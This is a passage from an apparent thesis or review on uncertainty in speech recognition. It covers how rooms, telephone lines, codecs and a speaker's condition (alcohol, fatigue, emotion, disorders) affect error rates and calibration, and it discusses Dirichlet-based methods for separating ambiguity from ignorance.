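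To isolate the effect of reverberation, *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026) combined clean audiobook clips with real room responses and ran five Whisper models on the clean and reverberant versions. Reverberation raised the word error rate (WER) by 2.31 percentage points for large-v3 and by 15.50 points for the smallest model. Both models received the same recordings, so most of the smallest model's extra errors came from its own limits, not from information lost in the room.

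Saini and colleagues added noise as well. Fifteen people read sentences in an echo-free chamber, and a simulator placed the recordings in 14 furnished rooms. The results for the 15 leading recognisers were:

| Condition | Mean WER | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Close microphone, no room | 4.4% | 3.8 to 5.4% |
| Room, SNR of 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7 to 15.1% |
| Room, 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9 to 29.5% |
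| Room, −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4 to 57.0% |

Recognisers with almost equal error rates on speech recorded close to the microphone differed by nearly 30 percentage points in the noisiest rooms. The smallest Whisper model, which was not among the 15 recognisers compared, had an error rate of 137% there because it repeated phrases and invented sentences. The SNR in this test counts echoes as part of the speech, so echo can blur one recording much more than another with the same SNR.

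In one office where the researchers had measured the room responses, mean WER was 29.0%, compared with 27.7% in the simulated version of that office. This suggests the simulation is realistic, but the comparison covers only one office, and most of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator.

### What a telephone line removes

Traditional telephone lines carry frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 Hz, and much of the energy that distinguishes "s" from "f" is above that range. According to *Evaluation of a Frequency-Lowering Algorithm for Adults With High-Frequency Hearing Loss*, telling "s" from other high-frequency consonants in the speech of women and children requires a bandwidth of at least 5 kHz. *Gender and vocal production mode discrimination using the high frequencies* describes experiments in which removing everything above 5 kHz made "s" harder to identify, especially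 for children.

Suppose a nurse reads out the ward code "S4" over the phone, and "S" and "F" are equally common in ward codes. The full sound might make "S" 50 times as likely as "F", while the part below 3,400 Hz makes it only twice as likely. A perfect model would give "S" a probability of 0.98 with the full sound and 0.67 over the phone, and the entropy would rise from 0.14 to 0.92 bits. The added uncertainty is aleatoric for that line, but the nurse can remove it by saying "S for sugar" or by calling on a line that carries higher frequencies.

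A recogniser that was never trained on telephone speech also has an epistemic problem. In its training data, a strong hiss at high frequencies usually meant "s", and a weak one "f". The telephone removes the strong hiss, so the recogniser may write "F" with high confidence. With training on telephone speech, it could learn that the two letters sound alike over the telephone, and its confidence should then fall towards 0.67.

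Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, separated errors caused by lost information from errors caused by unfamiliarity in a related task, finding where each word of a known transcript starts and ends. Versions of Whisper trained for this on clean recordings placed the boundaries an average of 10.4 milliseconds away from where people had marked them. When the same speech went through six simulated telephone conditions, the error rose to between 16.5 and 17.8 milliseconds, mostly because of the narrow frequency range. After Zolkepli put half of the training clips through the same simulation, the telephone conditions added only 0.4 to 0.9 milliseconds, so about 90% of the added error had come from unfamiliarity.

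The training also reduced the error on two codecs it had not included, from 17.6 to 12.2 milliseconds. The error on one of them, which is used in mobile networks, was still 12.9 milliseconds. Adding that codec to the training reduced this only to 12.6, and Zolkepli concludes that the remaining error comes from information the codec discards.

These figures probably understate how much a telephone line degrades speech recognition, because the timing model receives the correct words and never has to distinguish "S" from "F". The benefit was also smaller on real landline calls, where the error fell only from 24.5 to 23.2 milliseconds. The simulation did not match real lines exactly, since it removed everything below 300 Hz, while call-centre recordings that Zolkepli measured typically reached down to 94 Hz.

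### Codecs, restoration and lost data

Basu, K J and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting ASR performance*, ran two Hindi recognisers on the same recordings after different kinds of processing. Removing everything above 3,400 Hz left accuracy close to the original, while GSM, the codec of older mobile networks, consistently reduced it. GSM's compression is a more likely cause than its narrow frequency range, which Basu and colleagues blame, because narrowing the range alone did little harm.

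The small effect of the narrow range seems to conflict with Zolkepli's result, but the Hindi recognisers' training may already have included telephone-like audio. An average WER also gives little weight to cases like the ward code. Context usually shows whether a word began with "s" or "f" in an ordinary sentence, but often not in a code or an unfamiliar name.

Restoring the missing frequencies with a neural network raised the word error rate, even though the result sounded better to people. Tamiti, Dipto and colleagues (2026), in *UDSS-BWE*, explain that the remaining sound gives only weak clues to the high-frequency part of consonants such as "s", so several reconstructions are plausible. Software that picks one can turn an ambiguous sound into a clear one, and nothing in the recogniser's input then shows that the sound was a guess.

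Newer codecs are neural networks. Developers train most of them mainly on clean speech, according to Park, Takamichi and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens*. *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?* (2026) found that codecs with lower bitrates tended to give a higher WER on conversations in African-accented English, with a correlation of −0.76 between bitrate and WER over 23 settings. Adapting one codec to such speech recovered most of the small amount of accuracy it had lost.

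The way a codec is trained can also cause damage that looks unavoidable. *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) describes a codec that encoded speech at 6.25 frames per second and gave a WER of 107.4%. Its training clips lasted only 0.38 seconds, or about two frames. When the researchers fixed the number of frames per clip instead of the duration, the WER fell to 15.37% at the same frame rate, even though each frame still had to represent 2.6 speech sounds on average. A recogniser could not have recovered the words from the original codec's output, so for the recogniser the uncertainty was aleatoric, but the codec's developers could still remove it by changing the training.

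Packet loss can delete a whole consonant, and bursts of wrong bits do similar damage. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested such bursts on two codecs, one for mobile calls and one for emergency radio. People did better with the mobile codec at every burst length. Whisper did too when the bursts were longer, but it did better with the radio codec when they were short, so a line that people find clearer is not always better for a recogniser.

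### Confidence on unfamiliar channels

These experiments on rooms and codecs measured errors, but researchers have seldom tested how the channel affects calibration. In 2025, Huo and colleagues called calibration largely unexplored even for added noise. Jia and Van hamme's tests with six types of microphone are an exception. So it is unclear whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy when a speaker moves away from the microphone or switches to a telephone.

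*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested recognisers for hallucinations on up to 1,000 clips from each of several collections. GPT-4o mini, a language model, judged whether each output contained a hallucination by comparing it with the correct transcript. The model agreed with a human judge in 60% of cases, while two human judges agreed with each other in 71%.

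The researchers also measured how far each collection was from LibriSpeech, the audiobook recordings they used as the starting point. They passed the recordings through a network that represents speech as vectors and compared the average vectors:

distance = average over the network's layers of |mean vector for LibriSpeech − mean vector for the new collection|²

Both WER and the hallucination rate rose almost linearly with this distance, and the correlation for hallucinations was 0.91. Some of the results for Whisper large-v3 were:

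| Collection | WER | Clips with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Audiobooks with noise | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Medical conversations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Supreme Court speech | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| Home recordings | 32.4% | 15.8% |
| Air traffic control | 65.3% | 17.6% |

The medical and court recordings had almost the same WER, but hallucinations were more than three times as common in the court recordings. Air traffic control did not fit the pattern because counting "23" as an error where the reference had "two three" made its WER artificially high.

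### Why the channel's share is unknown

The jump from 2.2% on audiobooks to 23.4% in meetings does not measure the effect of the microphones alone, because the topics, speakers and speaking style changed too. The distance measure does not separate these causes, because the network that produced the vectors was built to represent what sentences mean as well as how they sound. A change of topic can therefore increase the distance even if the microphone stays the same.

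Abdelkhalik (2026), in *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go*, describes the same problem in Saudi and Gulf call centres, where callers mix dialects and languages and read out long account numbers, all over narrow telephone lines. Improvements from training on such calls are equally hard to interpret:

- Bunyang (2026), in *Domain-Adaptive ASR for Telephony AI Agents*, reduced the character error rate on a Thai company's calls from 23.31% to 9.04%, partly with recordings from the company's own live system.
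- *Responsible ASR* (2026) reports a WER of 12.3% for Indian English on narrow-band recordings after training that included 50 hours of similar speech. The conversations were about city transport, and the paper suggests that commercial systems did poorly because they lacked training on that topic.

In both cases the recognisers could learn the vocabulary along with the sound of the line. Further training can also reduce accuracy. In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), recognisers trained further on read speech lost the most accuracy on podcasts and improved on only one of six domains, parliamentary speech. The paper orders the domains by acoustic distance, but parliamentary speech is also closer in style to reading aloud.

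Goswami and Basu and colleagues isolated the effect of the channel by processing one set of recordings in several ways. Abdelkhalik did this too, by passing the test recordings through a telephone codec. But people may speak differently on a real call, for example by raising their voices on a bad line, and processed recordings do not include this.

### Giving unreliable moments less weight

Speaker verification systems have a direct way to represent a damaged signal. A network turns each short frame of sound into a vector, and the system combines these into one vector for the voice. In a design called the xi-vector, the network also estimates each frame's precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. The combined vector is a weighted average:

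voice vector = sum of (precision × frame vector) / sum of precisions

Li and Lee (2026) explain in *U³-xi* that both sums also include a starting guess, so the result for a very poor recording stays close to that guess. The result's variance is one divided by the sum of the precisions.

Suppose each vector is a single number, and two clear frames have values of 2.0 and 2.2 with a precision of 4 each. A damaged frame has a value of 8.0 and a precision of 0.5, and the starting guess is 0 with a precision of 1. The weighted average is 20.8 / 9.5, or about 2.2, while a plain average of the three frames would be about 4.1. The variance is 1 / 9.5, or about 0.11, but would be 0.4 if all three frames had a precision of 0.5.

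Ignoring a damaged frame works for identifying a voice because other frames can replace it. A speech recogniser can't do the same with the frame containing the "n" of "fifteen", since no other frame contains that sound.

The formula also treats the errors in different frames as independent. A telephone line tends to change every frame in a similar way, so a longer call does not average these errors out. But the estimated variance still falls with each new frame, so the system's confidence in a wrong voice vector can grow.

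The original xi-vector learned its precisions only indirectly, through training to identify the speaker. It also rescaled them within each recording, so they showed which frames were better but not which recordings were. U³-xi uses the estimated uncertainty during training to control how sharply the network separates speakers. The loss is then lower when hard recordings have high uncertainty and easy ones have low uncertainty. U³-xi also uses the surrounding frames to estimate precision.

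Li and Lee tested the estimates on a 60-second recording with noise that increased every ten seconds, from none to −20 dB. The precision fell as the speech became severely damaged. On VoxCeleb1, a standard test set of celebrity voices, the full system's equal error rate was 21.1% lower than that of a widely used network that does not estimate uncertainty.

### When the estimates meet a new domain

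These uncertainty estimates can become misleading on a different kind of recording. *Towards Robust Uncertainty-Aware Speaker Modeling* (Li, Xiao and Lee, July 2026) reported this for systems trained on VoxCeleb2 and tested on CNCeleb, a Chinese collection. The paper also used a detection cost that assumes one comparison in 100 is a true match, so wrong acceptances count heavily. A system that rejects everyone has a cost of 1.

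On VoxCeleb1, using the uncertainty when comparing voices generally improved both the equal error rate and the detection cost. On CNCeleb, it reduced the equal error rate but usually raised the detection cost. Two systems reached a detection cost of 1.000, which means they did no better than rejecting everyone at the strict thresholds that this measure emphasizes.

As a repair, the researchers adjusted only the part of the network that estimates uncertainty, using CNCeleb recordings without speaker labels. They described the uncertainty values from the original training data with a bell curve, then trained the network to make the new values more probable under that curve. For their most robust system, the results on CNCeleb were:

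| System | Equal error rate | Detection cost |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimates | 12.58% | 0.573 |
| Uncertainty used in comparisons | 10.56% | 0.624 |
| Uncertainty used, after the repair | 11.67% | 0.526 |

The repair lowered the detection cost but lost part of the earlier improvement in equal error rate. The evidence for miscalibration is indirect, because Li and colleagues did not compare the estimated uncertainties with the actual size of the errors. They attribute the mismatch to channels and recording conditions, but CNCeleb also differs from the training data in language.

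Pulling the new values towards the old ones makes sense if the new recordings are about as informative as the old ones. If the new recordings come from a line that removes much of the voice, their uncertainty should be higher, and pulling the values back could hide the loss of information.

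## The speaker's condition: emotion, alcohol, fatigue and impaired speech

A telephone line changes speech after it has left the mouth. Tiredness, alcohol, strong emotion and speech disorders change it earlier, so even a perfect microphone would record the difference. Suppose a nurse at the end of a night shift dictates "take fifteen milligrams". Three different questions can then have uncertain answers:

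| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| Which words did the nurse say? | Tiredness blurs the final "n", so the recogniser gives "fifteen" and "fifty" similar probabilities |
| What state is the nurse in? | Monitoring software estimates a probability of 0.6 that the nurse is tired |
| How sure is the nurse of the dose? | The nurse pauses before "fifteen" because the chart is hard to read |

A recogniser's confidence in the words does not show whether the speaker is sure of them or what condition the speaker is in. A recogniser can be right to give "fifteen" a confidence of 0.99 even when the nurse who said it is only guessing the dose, and a drunk caller's speech may be easy to transcribe even when it is hard to tell that the caller is drunk.

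### How a speaker's condition changes speech

In the Alcohol Language Corpus, a German collection, the same people spoke once drunk and once sober. According to the Institute of Phonetics and Speech Processing's *Speech of Intoxicated Speakers*, pitch generally rose with alcohol and the vocal folds vibrated less regularly. The sounds "s" and "sh" became more alike, but contrary to the stereotype, the drunk speakers did not replace one with the other. Silent pauses became longer and more frequent in most kinds of speech, and in reading aloud they lasted 19% longer on average. The institute reports a fall in speaking rate in one passage and a rise in another.

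Between 60 and 80% of the speakers showed clear signs of drinking, but some hid it almost perfectly, and a few seemed more sober when drunk.

These changes cause different kinds of uncertainty. When "s" and "sh" merge, the added uncertainty is aleatoric. A raised pitch usually leaves the words intelligible, so any extra errors are more likely to come from a lack of similar training data. Pauses and broken-off words also disrupt the context that a recogniser uses to predict the next word.

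### Recognising drunk speech

Zhang, Weninger and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Intoxicated Speech Recognition*, trained a recogniser on sober recordings from this corpus and tested it on 50 other speakers, whose blood alcohol ranged from 0.28 to 1.75 per mille (the common legal limit for driving is 0.5). The word error rate (WER) was 48.5% for sober speech and 52.1% for drunk speech. This type of recogniser is now obsolete, so the difference between the two error rates is more informative than the rates themselves.

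The effect depended strongly on the task. The WER rose from 10.3% to 23.6% on tongue twisters, by 6.5 percentage points on commands for a car, and by 4.0 points on spontaneous speech, which made up about two thirds of the words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the WER rose less on commands than on tongue twisters because drunk people often pronounce commands slowly and with exaggerated care.

The comparison is unusually well controlled, with the same speakers, acoustic environment and supervisor in both sessions. But the sober session always came second, at least two weeks later, so some of the difference may come from the speakers having already practised the tongue twisters once.

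When Zhang and colleagues added drunk speech to the training data, the WER fell from 52.1% to 50.0% on drunk speech. It also fell from 48.5% to 47.1% on sober speech, probably because the recogniser had 50% more training recordings. The gap between the two shrank only from 3.6 to 2.9 points. Either the drunk recordings contained less information, or 3,120 extra utterances were too few to train the recogniser properly on drunk speech. They did not measure confidence, so the experiment does not show whether it was also lower on drunk speech.

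### Broken words and slack articulation

Sober, healthy speakers can differ more from one another than drunk and sober speech did in that experiment. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, Wormald and Harrington (2026) returned to the thirteen young British men whose transcripts Harrington and colleagues had analysed for changes of meaning. WER was between 6% and 8.5% for nine of the men, but ranged from 3.1% to 32.4% across all thirteen.

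The number of hesitations did not predict which speakers would be hard to transcribe. The man who hesitated most, 111 times in five minutes, had a typical number of errors in his transcript because he mainly said "uh" and "um", and the recogniser transcribed 93% of these correctly across the group. It correctly transcribed 73 to 78% of repeated or abandoned phrases, but only 30 to 56% of repeated or broken-off words.

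Speaking speed did not predict errors any better. The man with the fewest errors spoke at 5.7 syllables per second and moved his tongue and lips precisely. The man with the most spoke at 6.0, with markedly slack articulation and his tongue held unusually far forward, and often broke off in the middle of a word. Wormald and Harrington conclude that such features together help explain the errors but do not predict them systematically. With thirteen speakers and a single researcher rating the vocal settings, the study could not separate the effects of the features.

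They also describe the worst case as the limit of what a recogniser can reasonably be expected to do. That may set the limit too low. Analysts wrote the reference transcripts from the same recordings, so trained listeners could recover most of the words after several attempts. Much of this speaker's 32% is therefore unlikely to be aleatoric. Wormald and Harrington did not examine confidence scores either.

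### Fatigue, raised voices and speech disorders

Fatigue tends to make speech slower, flatter in pitch and less precise, so it probably causes the same kinds of recognition errors as slack articulation. Its effect is hard to isolate because people tire gradually and differ in how much their voices change. A fair test would record the same speakers reading the same words when rested and when tired, with some speakers starting rested and others starting tired, so that practice could not explain any difference.

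People in noisy places raise their voices without meaning to, which phoneticians call the Lombard effect. Pitch rises, vowels lengthen and more of the energy moves to higher frequencies. At the same signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), people usually understand this speech better than ordinary speech, but a recogniser trained mostly on calm speakers has had little training on it. Tests that add noise to finished recordings, as Huo and colleagues did with Whisper, leave this effect out, so they may overestimate or underestimate the harm done by real noise.

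Dysarthria and aphasia both impair speech but cause different problems for a recogniser. In dysarthria, the speech muscles are weak or poorly coordinated, which blurs consonants and changes the rhythm. Wu and Lee (2026), in *ASR for Affective Speech*, cite earlier work in which synthetic speech in the training data improved recognition of dysarthric speakers, so at least part of the uncertainty is epistemic.

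Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. A person with aphasia may clearly pronounce the wrong word, such as "fork" for "spoon". If the context suggests "spoon", a recogniser that relies heavily on context might write "spoon" despite the clear sound, the kind of error that Glazer and colleagues provoked in Whisper. A therapist reading the transcript would not see the symptom.

### Is emotional speech harder to recognise?

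It seems natural to expect neutral speech to be the easiest to transcribe, since emotion changes pitch, loudness and articulation. IEMOCAP, a collection of conversations between ten professional actors, gives a different picture. Li (2025), in *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration*, reports these figures:

| Emotion | WER | Utterances with fewer than ten words |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 22.8% | 44.8% |
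| Sad | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Neutral | 36.3% | 60.5% |
| Happy | 38.9% | 55.7% |

Li attributes the poor result on neutral speech to its many short utterances. These give a recogniser little context. On IEMOCAP, the recogniser wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 46.4% on utterances of up to ten words and 25.0% on those of thirty or more.

However, length probably explains only a small part of the gap. Neutral speech had about 16 percentage points more short utterances than angry speech. If every short utterance had a WER of 46.4% and every longer one had 25.0%, this would add only about 3 points to the WER of neutral speech, and the actual gap is 13.5 points. The calculation is rough, because a "yeah" and a nine-word sentence both count as short. But happy speech had fewer short utterances than neutral speech and a higher WER, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

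A fair comparison would have the same people say the same words in each emotion, at the same distance from the same microphone. In IEMOCAP, the words differ between emotions because the actors followed scripts or improvised. Researchers would also have to decide whether to equalise loudness, since angry people tend to speak louder, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio. Recordings at their original loudness would show the total effect of anger, while equalised recordings would show only the effect of other changes in the voice.

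Li used the usual four-emotion version of IEMOCAP, which leaves out about 45% of the recordings because the annotators did not agree on a label or chose an emotion outside the four. The figures therefore describe only the clearer examples of each emotion.

Two other collections show partly the same pattern. In MELD, drawn from the television series *Friends*, anger and sadness had the lowest WERs, at about 53%, compared with 58.3% for neutral speech and 59.9% for joy. Surprise had the highest, at 65.3%, and 83% of the surprised utterances were short. *Vox-Profile* (Feng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also found lower error rates for sad speech and higher ones for happy speech in podcasts. Happy speech therefore seems fairly generally harder to recognise than sad speech, but none of these comparisons kept the words the same across emotions.

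### Giving the same sentences different emotions

Wu and Lee kept the words the same across emotions by using synthetic voices. They used three speech synthesisers to produce angry, happy, neutral, sad and surprised versions of sentences from LibriSpeech's audiobooks, which Qwen2-Audio then transcribed. On the test sentences, its WER was 1.7% for the original readings and 3.6%, 7.4% and 9.2% for the three synthesisers. Most of the errors were substitutions.

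Wu and Lee attribute the increase to emotion because an automatic measure rated the sound quality of all three synthesisers as good. But a synthesiser can sound good and still get words wrong. The figures also combine neutral and emotional versions. If the neutral versions contained just as many errors, the cause would be the synthesis, not the emotion. The synthesiser with the highest WER also produced mostly speech that a separate model rated as low in emotional intensity, which makes emotion less likely to be the main cause.

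Tests on real recordings provide stronger evidence. Wu and Lee trained Qwen2-Audio on synthetic utterances selected because they were clearly emotional and had caused more substitutions than the original readings. With the best synthesiser, WER on IEMOCAP fell from 9.3% to 8.7%, while WER on the original audiobooks rose only from 1.7% to 1.8%. Training on all of a synthesiser's output instead raised WER on IEMOCAP to between 10.4% and 13.8%. Selective training helped most with the most emotional speech, so some of the original errors in that speech came from a lack of suitable training data.

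### Confidence across emotions

Li also compared confidence scores on IEMOCAP from two recognisers, a modern end-to-end network called a Conformer and an older-style system built with the Kaldi toolkit. The ranges below cover average scores for utterances of four different lengths:

| Emotion | Conformer | Kaldi | Kaldi after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.96 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.61–0.62 |
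| Sad | 0.92–0.97 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.58–0.61 |
| Neutral | 0.91–0.96 | 0.81–0.89 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Happy | 0.92–0.95 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.57–0.59 |

Confidence was generally high for angry speech, as it should be given that angry speech had the lowest word error rate (WER), but the scores varied little between emotions. The WERs for angry and happy speech were 16 points apart, while the Conformer's average confidence scores differed by only 0.01 to 0.04. Li does not say which recogniser produced the WERs for each emotion, so the calibration error for each emotion is unknown.

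The Conformer was overconfident overall. Its confidence scores averaged 0.97 for right words and 0.87 for wrong words, and its WER on IEMOCAP was 27.1%. If about a quarter of the words it wrote were wrong, its average confidence would be about 0.95 (0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.87), while only 75% of the words would be right.

Li adjusted Kaldi's confidence scores with the toolkit's standard calibration procedure. This lowered the average score from 0.95 to 0.62 for correct words and from 0.70 to 0.53 for wrong words. If a third of the words were wrong, as Kaldi's WER of 36.8% roughly suggests, the average score went from about 0.20 too high to about 0.08 too low.

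The adjustment also removed most of the differences between emotions, which Li describes as treating them more equally. But if a recogniser gets many more words wrong in happy speech, nearly identical scores hide this from the user, as the constant scorer's did for noisy words. *ASR and Emotional Speech* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind this part of the thesis, also reports that confidence rose with utterance length for every emotion in MELD but barely changed with length in a collection of YouTube monologues, so a correction learned from one collection may not suit another.

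### Why listeners disagree about emotion

There may be no single right answer when software estimates a speaker's emotion, a problem that transcription mostly avoids. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors*, counted how often annotators agreed in the IEMOCAP dataset. Three people labelled each of the 10,039 utterances. All three chose the same emotion for only 24% of them, and for another 25% no single emotion had the most votes.

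Speakers often feel a mixture of emotions and express them differently. Emotion categories overlap, so one listener may label a recording "sad" and another may label it "frustrated". Listeners also notice different things, and the same person may label a recording differently on two occasions. Better microphones and larger training sets would not remove most of this disagreement.

Researchers usually keep the majority label and discard utterances without one. If two annotators choose "angry" and one chooses "sad", the training label becomes "angry". A soft label records the vote as 0.67 for "angry" and 0.33 for "sad". The choice of label also affects how a model's confidence is judged. A model that gives "angry" 0.67 looks underconfident against the majority label, but its score matches the annotators' votes exactly.

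### Representing both disagreement and ignorance

Soft labels still don't show how much is known about the split. If a model gives four emotions a probability of 0.25 each, listeners may have divided evenly over similar voices in its training data, or the data may have contained no similar voices. A Dirichlet distribution can represent the difference because it describes how plausible each possible set of probabilities is.

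In one common version, evidential deep learning, a network outputs an amount of evidence for each emotion. With K emotions, the calculation is:

S = sum of all the evidence + K

probability of an emotion = (its evidence + 1) / S

ignorance = K / S

Ignorance is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches zero as evidence accumulates. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition*, a 2026 paper on emotion recognition, gives the third row of this table as an example, and the other rows follow from the same formulas:

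| Evidence for angry, happy, neutral, sad | Probabilities | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 18, 0, 0, 18 | 0.475, 0.025, 0.025, 0.475 | 0.10 |

The probabilities are the same with no evidence as with nine units for each emotion, and their entropy is 2 bits in both cases, so a softmax output could not distinguish the two. The Dirichlet distribution can, because its entropy splits, like an ensemble's, into average entropy and disagreement between the plausible sets of probabilities. With no evidence, these are 1.56 and 0.44 bits. With nine units for each emotion, they are 1.95 and 0.05 bits. In the last row, the model has plenty of evidence that listeners split between anger and sadness.

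The formulas do not guarantee that a network's evidence accurately reflects its uncertainty, which also depends on how the network is trained. Wu and colleagues trained on each annotator's label separately, which preserves a distinction that soft labels lose. If three annotators each choose a different emotion, the average is the same as if each had chosen all three, but in the second case they agree that the emotion is mixed.

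They then tested whether the model's entropy could separate utterances that had a majority label from those that had none. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, for which guessing would score about 0.75 because three quarters of the utterances had a majority label. A model trained on majority labels scored 0.795, one trained on soft labels 0.834, and a combination of soft labels and the Dirichlet method 0.856. However, accuracy on the utterances with a majority label fell from 77.7% to 75.8%.

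### Emotion recognition in poor recordings

*Are you sure?* (Schrüfer, Milling and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of estimating uncertainty when emotion recognisers receive noisy, unfamiliar or meaningless sound: plain entropy, dropout sampling with 20 passes, evidential learning and prior networks. All the models used the same network and distinguished anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech. A prior network learns to output a sharply peaked Dirichlet distribution for familiar speech. It can also learn to output a flat one for unfamiliar sound, if the training data includes some.

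They added white noise to acted German speech, from an SNR of 30 dB down to −10 dB. Accuracy fell for every method, but the uncertainty estimates behaved differently:

| Method | As noise increased |
|---|---|
| Entropy and dropout sampling | Uncertainty fell for wrong answers, until right and wrong answers looked alike |
| Evidential learning | Uncertainty rose for all answers, but faster than accuracy fell |
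| Prior networks | Uncertainty rose for right answers and at first stayed stable for wrong ones |

Entropy and dropout sampling behaved most dangerously, because the models' confidence in their mistakes rose as the recordings got worse. Schrüfer and colleagues think the prior networks behaved best, since many right answers in heavy noise are lucky and should have low confidence.

Recordings without speech were even harder. Only the prior network trained on background sounds clearly separated them from speech. Its training sounds were everyday ambient noise, but it also gave high uncertainty to music and artificial noise. Evidential learning separated speech from non-speech slightly, and the other methods did not visibly separate them, so a Dirichlet output alone was not enough.

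No method's uncertainty closely matched the disagreement among listeners. The correlation between uncertainty and the share of listeners who agreed was between −0.08 and −0.27, where −1 would be perfect. One likely reason is that the models were trained on a single "true" emotion even when listeners disagreed. The listeners also chose from more than four emotions. However, all methods gave higher average uncertainty to emotions missing from the training data, such as fear and boredom.

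In *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty*, Omidi and Hansen (2026) trained a model directly on listeners' disagreement. They used MSP-Podcast 2.0, in which at least five people rated each of 267,905 utterances. Training on the distribution of votes instead of the winning label roughly halved the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the listeners' votes, from 1.67 to 0.81 on a measure where zero is a perfect match. The model's macro-F1 for naming the winning emotion, an average over the nine categories that combines missed and false detections, hardly changed, going from 28.7% to 29.2%. With the new training, macro-F1 was 34.1% where listeners mostly agreed and 17.5% where they disagreed most.

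Separating ambiguity from unfamiliarity remains difficult. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, a 2026 study of facial expressions, found that its aleatoric score, which should indicate ambiguity, had a correlation of 0.66 with disagreement between annotators. But its epistemic score, which should indicate unfamiliar images, had a correlation of 0.59 with the same disagreement. The two scores overlapped considerably, as Mucsányi and colleagues had found for ordinary photographs.

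### Judging drunkenness by ear

A blood test can show whether someone has been drinking, but listeners are poor at judging this from speech. In *Attention, sobriety checkpoint!*, Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2011) played 79 people recordings from the Alcohol Language Corpus, with equal numbers of drunk and sober examples. The listeners were right 55.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best listener reached 70.0% and an automatic classifier 66.6%.

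In tests by the Institute of Phonetics and Speech Processing in Munich, listeners who heard clips of two to eight seconds distinguished drunk from sober speech with 60 to 65% accuracy. A simple rule based on raised pitch could in theory have reached about 78%. The institute suggests that listeners do not trust this cue because stress, happiness and anger also raise pitch. A system that relied on it would face the same ambiguity outside the laboratory, where sober speakers may be stressed, happy or angry.

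Results on balanced recordings also overstate how useful a detector would be. Suppose one caller in twenty is drunk and a classifier correctly identifies 66.6% of drunk callers and the same share of sober ones. Out of 1,000 callers, it would flag about 33 of the 50 drunk ones and 317 of the 950 sober ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged callers would be drunk. A confidence score calibrated on the balanced recordings would be far too high for these callers.

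### How sure the speaker sounds

Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011), in *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, studied how certain speakers themselves sound and feel. Twenty people completed sentences aloud, either choosing between station names to finish a sentence such as "Take the red line to ..." or filling a gap with a word from a list that included very rare words. They could study the sentence for as long as they liked, but were signalled to speak 1.5 seconds after the options appeared. Different people therefore said the same words with different degrees of certainty. The speakers rated how sure they had been from 1 to 5, and five listeners rated how sure they sounded.

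The more a speaker paused, the less certain listeners judged them to be, and this was the strongest cue, with a correlation of −0.64. Longer total duration also went with lower perceived certainty (−0.59), while speaking rate hardly mattered (0.09). A model using the timing, pitch and loudness of the whole sentence predicted whether someone sounded certain, neutral or uncertain with 69% accuracy, compared with 56% for always choosing the most common answer. Measuring the doubtful word and its surroundings separately raised the accuracy to 75%.

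How certain speakers sounded was only loosely related to how certain they were, with a correlation of 0.42 between the listeners' ratings and the speakers' own. Some speakers sounded certain even when they were guessing. When listeners misjudged a speaker's certainty, they usually overestimated it. Their average rating was more than one point above the speaker's own in 41% of the utterances and more than one point below it in 8%.

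A pause is also ambiguous, because alcohol lengthens pauses and a tired speaker may be slow. If the nurse pauses before "fifteen", a voice agent has some reason to ask whether the dose is right, but it cannot conclude that the nurse doubts it. The recogniser's confidence score does not settle this, because it estimates whether the nurse said "fifteen", not whether fifteen milligrams is the correct dose. An audio language model at least receives the pause in its input, though it may not use it.

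## Why the transcript cannot restore what the recording showed

The transcript "take fifteen milligrams" does not include the nurse's pause before the number, the hiss on the line or the slurred final "n". Bad audio often produces odd text, so it may seem possible to judge from the words alone how far to trust them. The argument against this has four premises:

1. The recogniser computes the transcript from the recording.
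2. Different recordings can produce the same transcript.
3. A score computed from the text alone is then the same for all of these recordings.
4. The chance that the transcript is right differs between them.

If all four hold, no text-only score can be right for each recording, although it can be right on average.

### Three recordings of one sentence

Suppose a recogniser writes "take fifteen milligrams" for three equally common kinds of recording. The transcript is right 99% of the time for studio recordings, 80% for recordings from a noisy telephone line and 60% for recordings of a nurse whose speech is slurred. The best single confidence score based on the transcript alone is the average of these rates, 0.797.

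| Recording | Chance of being right | Brier score with the true chance | Brier score with 0.797 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studio | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.047 |
| Noisy telephone | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Slurred speech | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.279 |
| Average | 0.797 | 0.137 | 0.162 |

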